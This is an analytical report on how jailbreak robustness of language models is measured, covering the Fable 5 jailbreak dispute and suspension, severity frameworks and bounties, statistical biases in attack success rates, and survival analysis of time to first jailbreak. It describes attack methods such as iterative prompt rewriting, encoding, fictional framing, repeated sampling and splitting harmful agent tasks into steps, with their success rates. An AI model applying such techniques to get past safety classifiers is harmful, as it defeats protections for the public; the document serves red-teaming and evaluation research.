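Claude Fable 5 shows how much one report can matter. Anthropic released the model on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that went only to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. SecurityBrief Asia adds that an external bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours.

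Assuming a constant success rate, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above about one per 330 hours. This bound applies only to people like those testers. Anthropic had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks would exist, but the statement doesn't include a count of any that the testers found before release.

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, made the first public claim almost at once, announcing on X that the new model had been "liberated" and posting screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company argued that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals without defeating the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the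 outputs, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere.

The dispute is largely over what counts as success. Pliny counted answers on sensitive topics, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Each has an obvious interest in its own criterion. The security expert Schneier (2026) reported the bypass as fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. A database that relied on headlines would include a Fable 5 jailbreak that Anthropic's criterion would exclude.

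On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script to test for the cut-off, lost access at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that the company understood the cause to be a narrow jailbreak. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities. The post also said that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic played down both results. It found that less capable models could identify the same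 vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Most of this account comes from the company whose product was at stake, but one outsider who read the report agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told The Atlantic that the episode was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, although it had shown her the report. None of this shows whether the government had other grounds for concern.

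Restoring access took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, describes several weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

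By then Anthropic was calling the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far "minor", meaning that they reached only into a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. So a finding can count as a jailbreak because it got past a safeguard, even when the answer would do little harm.

Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, new releases across the industry would practically stop. The directive raised the stakes for anyone holding a similar finding, because a single narrow report had preceded the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users. In July, Pliny posted about withholding a technique because of the political climate. The claim is unverified and is an easy boast for a jailbreaker to make, but it is a public statement by a prominent reporter that the likely consequences affected what to release. The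 episode surrounding the directive also led Anthropic to open its channel for cyber jailbreaks, so it may have made some findings less likely to surface and others more likely.

### Severity ratings and larger bounties

Anthropic responded to the episode with a draft scale for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework in November 2026. Both rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to put to use, and how easy it is to find.

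On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, "informational", whatever its other features. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon finding are right, the jailbreak that preceded Fable 5's suspension would probably get this rating. The rating also depends on discoverability, where a technique that is already public gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since attackers can't easily use a technique they don't know. But it makes the ratings awkward as a measure of robustness, because publishing a jailbreak can raise its score even if the model hasn't changed.

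The Forum's version scores each of the four factors from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the gain in capability acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, and the Forum would leave it to ordinary policies and security ratings. The baseline moves as other models improve, so the same behaviour could earn a high score one year and a zero later. Comparing counts of "serious" jailbreaks across years is therefore risky.

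Kumari's *Explained* describes the framework as a way to help companies rank what they need to fix, but a rating system doesn't oblige anyone to publish the ratings. If developers did release their findings, a shared scale would make them easier to compare. If they released only the highest-rated ones, the public record would lose the narrow jailbreaks that now make up much of it. The framework is still provisional. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

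OpenAI changed its incentives in the same month. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a new security sprint with outside researchers and rewards of up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Higher rewards should bring OpenAI more reports, but only of flaws that its rules cover. The general ChatGPT bounty still excluded jailbreaks in July, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026). Where a bounty covers jailbreaks and requires an NDA, a larger reward could reduce the number made public, because people who would otherwise have posted their findings on X might sign the NDA instead.

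### The case for withholding

There is a good argument for keeping a working jailbreak private at least until the developer can block it, because publishing it sooner would let anyone use it, including people who could never have found it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* cites such information hazards as the reason experts review all its material on AI and cyber threats before publication. AI Frontiers criticizes NDAs but agrees that they should cover full prompts and harmful outputs.

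The disagreement is over how long the secrecy should last and how much it should cover. Software security researchers have long followed a compromise: they keep a flaw private for a few months while the maker fixes it, then publish. Since 1988 a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has received reports, passed them to every affected company and published advisories after the fix. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, although it depends on developers choosing to take part.

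Whether the compromise suits jailbreaks depends on how quickly developers can fix them. Google has argued that the work requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which would make a fixed deadline dangerous. AI Frontiers replies that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 case offers some support for this, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique within about two weeks. But that jailbreak was narrow, the company was under exceptional pressure, and the fix caused more refusals for ordinary users. A universal jailbreak could take much longer to fix.

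Much of the information needed to estimate robustness isn't dangerous in the same way. AI Frontiers proposes that an independent clearinghouse publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. Even a count can encourage attackers, who have more reason to keep looking if they know that somebody has found a universal jailbreak. Publishing after the fix would reduce that risk. Unless the clearinghouse also published the search effort and the failed attempts, a count could penalise developers who invite the most scrutiny, because their models would accumulate the most reports.

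## How selection pushes robustness estimates up and down

Even if everyone published everything they found, robustness estimates would still be inaccurate, because testers would choose which result to emphasize, which judge to trust, which attacks to run and how long to keep trying. Each choice can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

### Reporting the best of several results

Researchers who headline an attack's best setting tend to overstate how well that setting works. As an invented example, take an attack with 20 settings that all succeed on 40% of harmful requests, and suppose a researcher tests each setting on its own random sample of 100 requests. The measured rates will scatter around 40% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations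 above the mean, so

expected best result ≈ 40% + 1.87 × 4.9 points ≈ 49%

A researcher who reports only the most successful of several attacks might report a 49% success rate for an attack that works 40% of the time. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. When a developer chooses which defence to report, the error instead makes the model look more robust than it is. A developer who tries 20 equally good defences, each of which lets 40% of attacks through, and reports only the best result will claim that about 31% get through.

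The winner's curse weakens as the number of requests per setting grows. With 1,000 requests per setting, the expected best rate is about 43%. The curse also weakens if the researcher tests every setting on the same requests, because an easy sample then raises all 20 rates together.

Academic tests are often small enough for the curse to matter. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests and that some papers use as few as 40. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. The team also ran one gradient-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B in several defensible ways, varying details such as the chat template and numerical precision, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Some of that spread is probably real, since these details can affect how a model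 behaves. But a researcher who tries several versions and keeps the highest rate selects for lucky errors as well as real differences.

The usual remedy is to pick the setting on one set of requests and measure it on another. In the invented example, the chosen setting would then score 40% on average, because its luck on the first set would not carry over to the second.

### What an attacker gains by combining settings

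The success rate of the best single setting can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails with one setting can try another on the same request. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measures this with union coverage, the share of requests that at least one tested setting broke. It tests two kinds of attack on small open models, using 100 requests. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and the other hides the request in an encoding.

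| Attack and model | Settings tested | Average setting | Best setting | All settings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The combined coverage of all settings exceeds that of the best setting by 18 to 33 percentage points, so a headline rate of 81% from the best setting is too low for an attacker who tries them all. The same rate is too high for an attacker who picks a setting at random. In the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded about five times as often as the average setting.

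The winner's curse would disappear on new requests, but an attacker can keep combining settings for as long as that remains possible. The paper attributes the gain to different settings breaking different requests. Its figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that several attempts succeed more often than one.

With a single round of rewriting, three prompt templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of the requests on Mistral-7B. Together they broke 48%, close to the 49% (1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76) predicted if their successes were independent. This is what we would expect if every request were equally hard and each template were just another attempt. In that case, running the best template three times would break more of them, 56%. If some requests are much harder than others, repeating one template would gain less and variety would matter more. To distinguish these cases, a tester would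 have to run the best template three times and compare the result with the 48% from using all three templates.

### How a judge's mistakes change a success rate

All these rates depend on a judge, which can wrongly count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success. Let α be the true share of successes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge counts, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Then, on average,

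reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make each kind of mistake equally often on both systems, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee. The paper cites a case where two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models.

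False positives distort results most for robust models, because nearly all attacks on them fail and the judge can miscount each failure as a success. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will be 47.5%, but if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 5.9%. Halving that true rate to 0.5% would lower the measured rate only to about 5.4%.

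*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the largest audit of judges' errors in this setting, compared four automated judges with human labels. People graded 6,642 responses to 100 harmful requests on a five-point scale, with the top three grades counting as harmful. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On a subset of 2,746 responses, balanced between harmful and harmless for each pairing of model and attack, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and up to 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

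The audit also has a selection problem, because the team saved effort by labelling only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would score much better across all responses. But flagged responses matter most for an attack success rate, because they are the ones counted as successes. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports fewer responses at higher harm grades, which fits the counts.) The labellers were also lenient, since a response could count as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work.

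Using several judges may not help, because on some requests the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The team therefore proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. That should make results more reproducible, but the requests that are easiest to judge aren't necessarily ones that a malicious person would make.

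Judges can also make a model look too strong. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier counted no successes in 150 cases of an attack that uses fictional scenarios. A language model that graded the responses on how specific and convincing they were counted 56. Without human labels for these responses, we can't say which count was closer, but they can't both be right unless the judges define success differently.

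### Many attempts collect many mistakes

When a request counts as broken if any of many responses passes, the judge gets many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes a share f of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt failed. The same judge would look excellent if tested on single responses.

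Repeated attempts also find real failures, which are hard to separate from the false ones. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 160 supposedly harmful requests from the published set they had criticised, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each with a setting that made the output very random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The study that introduced those requests had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical and some of the requests were harmless, so 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model does something dangerous. But the result shows that a jailbreak given 50 tries needs to beat 50 tries of the plain request before its author can claim that the technique adds much.

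Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment that gives some idea of how much of the increase is real. They gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, at a common default setting. With one response per request, none of their three judges had counted any successes. With 100, the judge that looks for missing refusal phrases counted every request as broken, the trained classifier counted 80%, and the language model counted 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the share at about 42%. That review was informal and used subjective criteria, but it suggests that over half of the first judge's successes were mistakes and that repeated asking got real answers to roughly 21 requests that the model had refused the first time.

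Judge error could also explain part of the gain from combining settings. In the encoding attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the judge had 36 chances per request to flag a response wrongly. A false positive rate of 1% would alone produce a combined coverage of about 30%, compared with the 43% the team measured. But the judge's errors can't have been spread that evenly, because on Mistral-7B it flagged none of the 1,500 responses from 15 of the 36 settings. Any false positives there must have come from the other settings, perhaps because those responses looked more like real answers. Having people label a sample of the flagged responses would show how much of the coverage is real.

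Judge error can change how attacks rank. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of each request had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. The team then multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. After this adjustment, the same attack had the lowest rate.

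That correction is rough because it allows for only one flagged response per request, and an attack may produce several. If each flagged response has an independent 50% chance of being a real success, three of them will include at least one real success 87.5% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Multiplying by precision also doesn't account for successes that the judge missed, so it can make an estimate too low.

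Another possible correction is to run the judge more than once on each response. Many judges are language models whose output is partly random, so the same response can get different verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four kinds of attack on five open models and counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were harmful. This cut attack success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. When they set the judge's randomness to zero, requiring ten verdicts didn't lower the rates at all, so inconsistent verdicts explain the whole drop.

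Monteuuis and colleagues interpret the drop as the removal of inflated successes, but the rule is strict enough to remove real ones too. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The rule also fails to catch consistent errors, because the judge repeats them on every pass. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so the size of the drop may differ on other tests.

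### Old attacks on new models

Testing each new model with the same library of known attacks gives repeatable results, but developers can train against those attacks. Suppose a library's attacks all used to work 50% of the time. The developer trains the next model against 90% of them, which now work 2% of the time, while the remaining 10% work as well as before. The library then shows

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

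Now suppose that attackers use techniques from outside the library half the time, and that these still work 50% of the time. The rest of the time they pick from the library at random. Their success rate is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 6.8% = 28.4%

Attacks from the library succeed about a seventh as often as before, but the attackers' own success rate has fallen by less than half. These numbers are invented, and the error in the library's estimate depends mainly on how often attackers use something new. The 6.8% estimate would be exactly right for people who only copy published jailbreaks at random from the same library. Evaluations in which the attackers adapt to the defence generally find weaknesses that a fixed list of known attacks misses.

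A library can also bias robustness estimates downward for the model on which people found its attacks. Jailbreaks enter a library because they worked on some model. If some of them depend on that model's quirks, they will fail on the next model even if it is no more robust, and the older model will look worse by comparison.

Both problems affect the best-known counts of this kind. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks against every new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. Hall credits Anthropic with measurable progress from one generation to the next.

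The count fell from 91 to 11, which is 12% of its earlier level. In the invented library, the success rate fell to 14% of its earlier level, while attacks outside the library worked as well as before. So training against known techniques could explain all of a fall as steep as 0DIN's. A defence that works against new techniques could also explain it, and we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

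The post also omits facts needed to interpret the counts, including the size of the catalogue, what counted as working, and when and on which models people found the jailbreaks. If many of them came from researchers attacking Opus 4.7, that model's count of 130 would be high for the reason just described. 0DIN uses the post to advertise a scanner it sells for this kind of testing, which is a reason to want independent figures, though the falling counts make Anthropic look better more than they help 0DIN.

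Access to Fable 5 also ended three days after launch, and it is unclear whether 0DIN had finished running the catalogue by then. Hall calls 11 a minimum. An incomplete run probably can't explain the whole drop, though. If the jailbreaks 0DIN had tried were typical of the rest, it would have had to stop after about an eighth of the catalogue for the true count to be 91.

Some of the improvement may well be real hardening. Blocking known jailbreaks protects against everyone who relies on them, probably including most casual attackers. Fable 5's separate classifiers may also help against new attacks, since a classifier that checks the model's answer may detect dangerous content however the attacker obtained it. Anthropic's pre-release testers found no universal jailbreak, which also supports real hardening because they could try new ideas as well as old ones, but this is little evidence about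 narrow jailbreaks. A stronger test would run each of the three models against jailbreaks that people discovered on an unrelated model after all three had finished training.

### How one benchmark handles known attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to limit several of these errors at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with eleven known attacks. The share of responses judged unsafe rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's main measure is this difference of 7.57 percentage points, called the resilience gap.

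MLCommons shows its choice of attacks and the finished prompts only to approved auditors, so that developers can't train on the test. This protects future rounds of the benchmark, but it can't undo earlier training. All the attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a developer may already have trained against the same techniques without knowing that they were in the benchmark. The results therefore describe resistance to known kinds of attack, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge.

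The benchmark avoids the winner's curse by choosing each attack's settings on about 15 development requests and measuring its success on different ones. The choice is noisy because there are so few requests. If a setting's true success rate is 40%, its measured rate on 15 requests has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for each of the three models used in the comparison. The team may sometimes have picked a weaker setting, which would make the tested models look somewhat more robust.

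Another rule excludes any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, since attacks fitted to a model should work unusually well on it. After the tests had run, the team found that one of the tested models, Qwen2.5-7B, had also helped to write attack prompts. The report warns that this model's resilience gap may be too large. Only one of the eleven attacks used the model to write prompts, so dropping that attack would not change the model's grade.

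Comparing each model with itself also removes part of the judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates with and without an attack, the false positives that both conditions share cancel out:

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × (true gap)

The reported gap then has the right sign but is too small, because TPR − FPR is less than 1. Maple and colleagues found that attacked responses are harder to judge, which makes the cancellation fail.

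They checked the judge on 859 responses with human labels. It wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if every response were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Presumably the labelled set contained a larger share of difficult responses than the full run, so we can't use its error rates to correct the benchmark's results. The team cautions against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, and it is withholding each model's results by harm category until it can add margins of error.

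Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood some disguised requests, that the judge may not have understood some disguised answers, or that the models may have recognised the form of the attack and refused because of it. The last explanation would be an example of the known-attack problem, since a model trained to spot familiar disguises can do very well on this test and still respond unsafely to an unfamiliar one.

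Attacks that encode the request can fail on a weak model because the model can't decode them. This is a poor kind of robustness, since the same attacks can start to work on a more capable successor unless its safety training covers the encoded form.

### Unequal search effort

Counts of jailbreaks from different models are hard to compare when people searched one much longer than the other. Suppose model A has 50 working techniques and model B has 20, so A is more vulnerable. People spend 200 hours attacking A and 2,000 hours attacking B, perhaps because B is more famous. On both models they find any given technique at a rate of λ = 0.001 per hour. The discovery function gives

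finds on A = 50 × (1 − exp(−0.2)) ≈ 9

finds on B = 20 × (1 − exp(−2)) ≈ 17

B now looks almost twice as vulnerable as A. Next, suppose that finders publish 80% of the jailbreaks for A but only 30% of those for B, whose developer runs a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement. The public record will contain about 7 jailbreaks for A and 5 for B. The ranking reverses again and is now correct, but only because the reporting error happens to offset the search error. A has more public jailbreaks on average only if its reporting rate is more than 1.9 times B's, and even at 80% and 30%, B would have more by chance about a fifth of the time.

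Dividing finds by hours only partly solves the problem. Searchers found 0.045 techniques per hour on A and 0.0086 on B, which makes A look five times as vulnerable when it has only 2.5 times as many techniques. B's rate is low partly because searchers found most of its techniques early, and their later hours produced little. Comparing the models after the same number of hours is more accurate. In the first 200 hours, searchers would have found an average of 3.6 techniques on B, compared with 9.1 on A, which gives the correct ratio of 2.5. A tester can make that comparison only with a record of when each find occurred.

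If techniques are harder to find on one model than on the other, even an equal-hours comparison does not give the ratio of the number of techniques that work on each. It reflects both how many techniques work and how hard they are to find. This combined measure may be more useful to someone who wants to know what an attacker could find in 200 hours.

Unequal testing effort could have reversed the ranking of two models in the experiments on combining settings. After one round of rewriting, the best template succeeded on 35% of requests to Qwen3-0.6B and 24% to Mistral-7B. After three rounds, it succeeded on 75% and 69%. Qwen3-0.6B did worse both times, but a tester who spent three rounds on Mistral-7B and one on Qwen3-0.6B would have reported 69% and 35%, and concluded that Mistral-7B was far easier to break.

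The same thing can happen when researchers compare attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. An attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, and a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were capped at five responses, the fictional scenarios succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The experiment used 50 requests, and the team didn't repeat it to see how much the rates vary by chance.

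Public counts rarely come with even this much information about effort. Hall expects 0DIN's count for Fable 5 to rise once tens of thousands of researchers can attack the model again. If it does, the increase will partly reflect the extra searching, and a reader who sees only the new total could wrongly conclude that the model has become less robust.

The table shows when each effect makes a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

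| Effect | The model looks too weak when | The model looks too strong when |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best result | a researcher reports the highest of several noisy success rates, measured on the requests used to choose it | a developer reports the lowest of several noisy rates, or a reader takes the best single setting as the limit for an attacker who can combine settings |
| Judge error | false positives outnumber missed successes, which is most likely when real successes are rare or each request gets many attempts | missed successes outnumber false positives |
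| Testing with known attacks | many of the attacks entered the library because they worked on that model | the developer has trained against the library and attackers also use techniques from outside it |
| Unequal search effort | people searched it for longer than the models in the comparison | people searched it for less time than the models in the comparison |
| Unequal reporting | finders published a larger share of its jailbreaks than of other models' | finders published a smaller share of its jailbreaks than of other models' |

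## Measuring the effort to a first jailbreak when some searches fail

To compare two models after the same number of hours, a tester has to know when each successful search found a jailbreak and how long each failed search lasted. FAR.AI's two failed searches for a universal jailbreak, for example, put a lower limit on the effort an attacker would need but left the actual amount unknown. If the tester drops the failures, only the quicker searches remain and the model looks easier to break than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, avoids this by treating a failed search as a censored observation, meaning that the first success would have come at some unknown time after the search stopped.

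Researchers have already used the method on similar problems. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to how long flaws in the Linux operating system stay unfixed. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies it to how many responses a tester has to sample before a model produces an unsafe one. If only one response in a million is unsafe, a test of ten responses per prompt will almost always end before one appears, so nearly all the observations will be censored.

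### Ten searches, five of them successful

In an invented example, ten equally skilled people each try to jailbreak the same model. Their searches end at 1, 2, 2, 4, 6+, 7, 10+, 10+, 10+ and 10+ hours, where a plus sign means no success yet. The five who succeeded took 3.2 hours on average, but the other five hadn't succeeded when they stopped.

Let T be the time a search needs for its first success, so that the survival function S(t) is P(T > t). If time comes in steps, such as whole hours or numbered attempts, the hazard is the chance of succeeding at step t after failing at every earlier one:

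h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

A model that is unbroken after t steps has held out at each of them, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The Kaplan–Meier estimator replaces each hazard with the share of remaining searchers who succeed at that time. If n searchers remain just before a success time and d of them succeed at it, the estimate at t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all success times up to t.

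| Hours | Still searching (n) | Successes (d) | 1 − d/n | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 48% |

The person who stopped at six hours counts as still searching at one, two and four hours, then drops out of the calculation. The estimator in effect treats this person as if they would have fared like the five who carried on, and divides that person's tenth of the total among the five. Each of them then counts for 12% instead of 10%. Four of them were still unsuccessful at ten hours, which gives the 48%.

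The median is the time at which survival first falls to a half or below, which is 7 hours. We can't estimate an ordinary mean without guessing how long the last four searches would have taken. But we can estimate the mean restricted to ten hours, which counts any longer search as ten. It is the area under the survival curve:

1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.48 × 3 ≈ 6.5 hours

Assuming a constant hazard gives a much larger estimate. The ten people searched for 62 hours in total and had five successes, so the estimated rate is 5/62 per hour and the mean time to a success is 62/5, or 12.4 hours.

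These averages differ mainly because they measure different things. The 3.2 hours is the average among people who succeeded within the time they had, which favours short searches. The 6.5 hours is what a team should expect to spend per search if it always stops at the first success or at ten hours. The 12.4 hours also includes time beyond the tenth hour, which nobody observed. Restricted to ten hours, the constant-hazard model gives a mean of 6.9 hours, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The other 5.5 hours come from assuming that the remaining searches would keep succeeding at the same rate.

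That assumption looks doubtful even in this small example. The first five hours of each search produced four successes in 39 hours overall, and the later hours produced one in 23. With so few successes the drop could be chance, but real attacks can show the same pattern. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated attack that refines its prompts in steps. Against Fable 5, 247 of its 477 successes came at the first step, and new successes were much rarer by the third. Successes also become rarer under a constant hazard, because fewer requests remain unbroken. But a constant hazard would have to be about a half to produce half the successes at the first of many steps, and then hardly any requests would survive five or six steps. The paper describes the models' remaining refusals as stable, which fits a falling hazard better.

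Kaplan–Meier doesn't require a constant hazard, but it does assume that each person's reason for stopping is unrelated to how close they were to success. This assumption holds for someone who stops at six hours because a shift ends, but probably not for someone who gives up because nothing is working. Here the possible error is limited because only one person stopped early. Survival at ten hours would be 40% if that person would have succeeded a minute later, and 50% if they would have failed until the end.

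The small number of searches matters more. At ten hours, the usual 95% confidence interval, which uses Greenwood's 1926 variance formula, runs from 16% to 74%.

### Why equal budgets make the estimator simple

When every search either succeeds or runs to the same limit, Kaplan–Meier gives a number that anyone could get by counting. Nobody drops out early, so the number still searching at one success time is the number left over from the last. Each factor (1 − d/n) is therefore the number left after a success time divided by the number left before it, and all the middle terms cancel:

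(9/10) × (7/9) × (6/7) × … = number still unbroken / number at the start

If the person who stopped at six hours had continued to ten without success, the estimate would be 5/10, the share not yet broken. So for a benchmark that gives every request the same budget, the attack success rate is one minus the last point of the survival curve. The earlier points give the success rate for every smaller budget in the same way.

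Some tests continue after the first success, which allows a better estimate if the attempts are interchangeable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes 10,000 random variations of each prompt, some of which worked. If H of G variations work, the chance that a random selection of N contains none of them is C(G − H, N) / C(G, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of ten variations work, three chosen at random will all fail 56/120, or 47%, of the time. This method uses the result of every variation, whereas Kaplan–Meier would use only the position of the first success.

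A failed search never shows that success was impossible. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark of physical robots, separates hard failures, after which the robot can't complete the task, from timeouts, where it might have finished with more time, and treats only timeouts as censored. Jailbreak searches have no obvious equivalent of a hard failure, since a person who has run out of ideas can't show that nobody else will succeed.

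### Counting strategies until the first success

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun et al., 2026) uses survival analysis to measure how many attack strategies it takes to misuse an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools. Its system, STING, uses one language model to plan how to break a harmful task into steps and another to pursue each plan in conversation. Two automated judges check for refusals and completed steps. A strategy counts as a jailbreak only if the agent completes every step.

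The test used 44 harmful behaviours from the public benchmark AgentHarm, each in four versions that vary in detail and in whether they include hints about which tools to use, for a total of 176 prompts. STING tried up to ten strategies on each prompt, with at most ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. Every unbroken prompt is therefore censored at ten strategies, so the discovery curves, which plot one minus survival, show the share of prompts broken so far.

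The table gives results for attacks in English. Task completion is AgentHarm's own score for how much of the harmful task the agent carried out. The last two columns give scores for the best strategy on each prompt.

| Model | Prompts broken within ten strategies | Completion, single request | Completion, five strategies | Completion, ten strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% |
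| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 68% | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 29% | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% |

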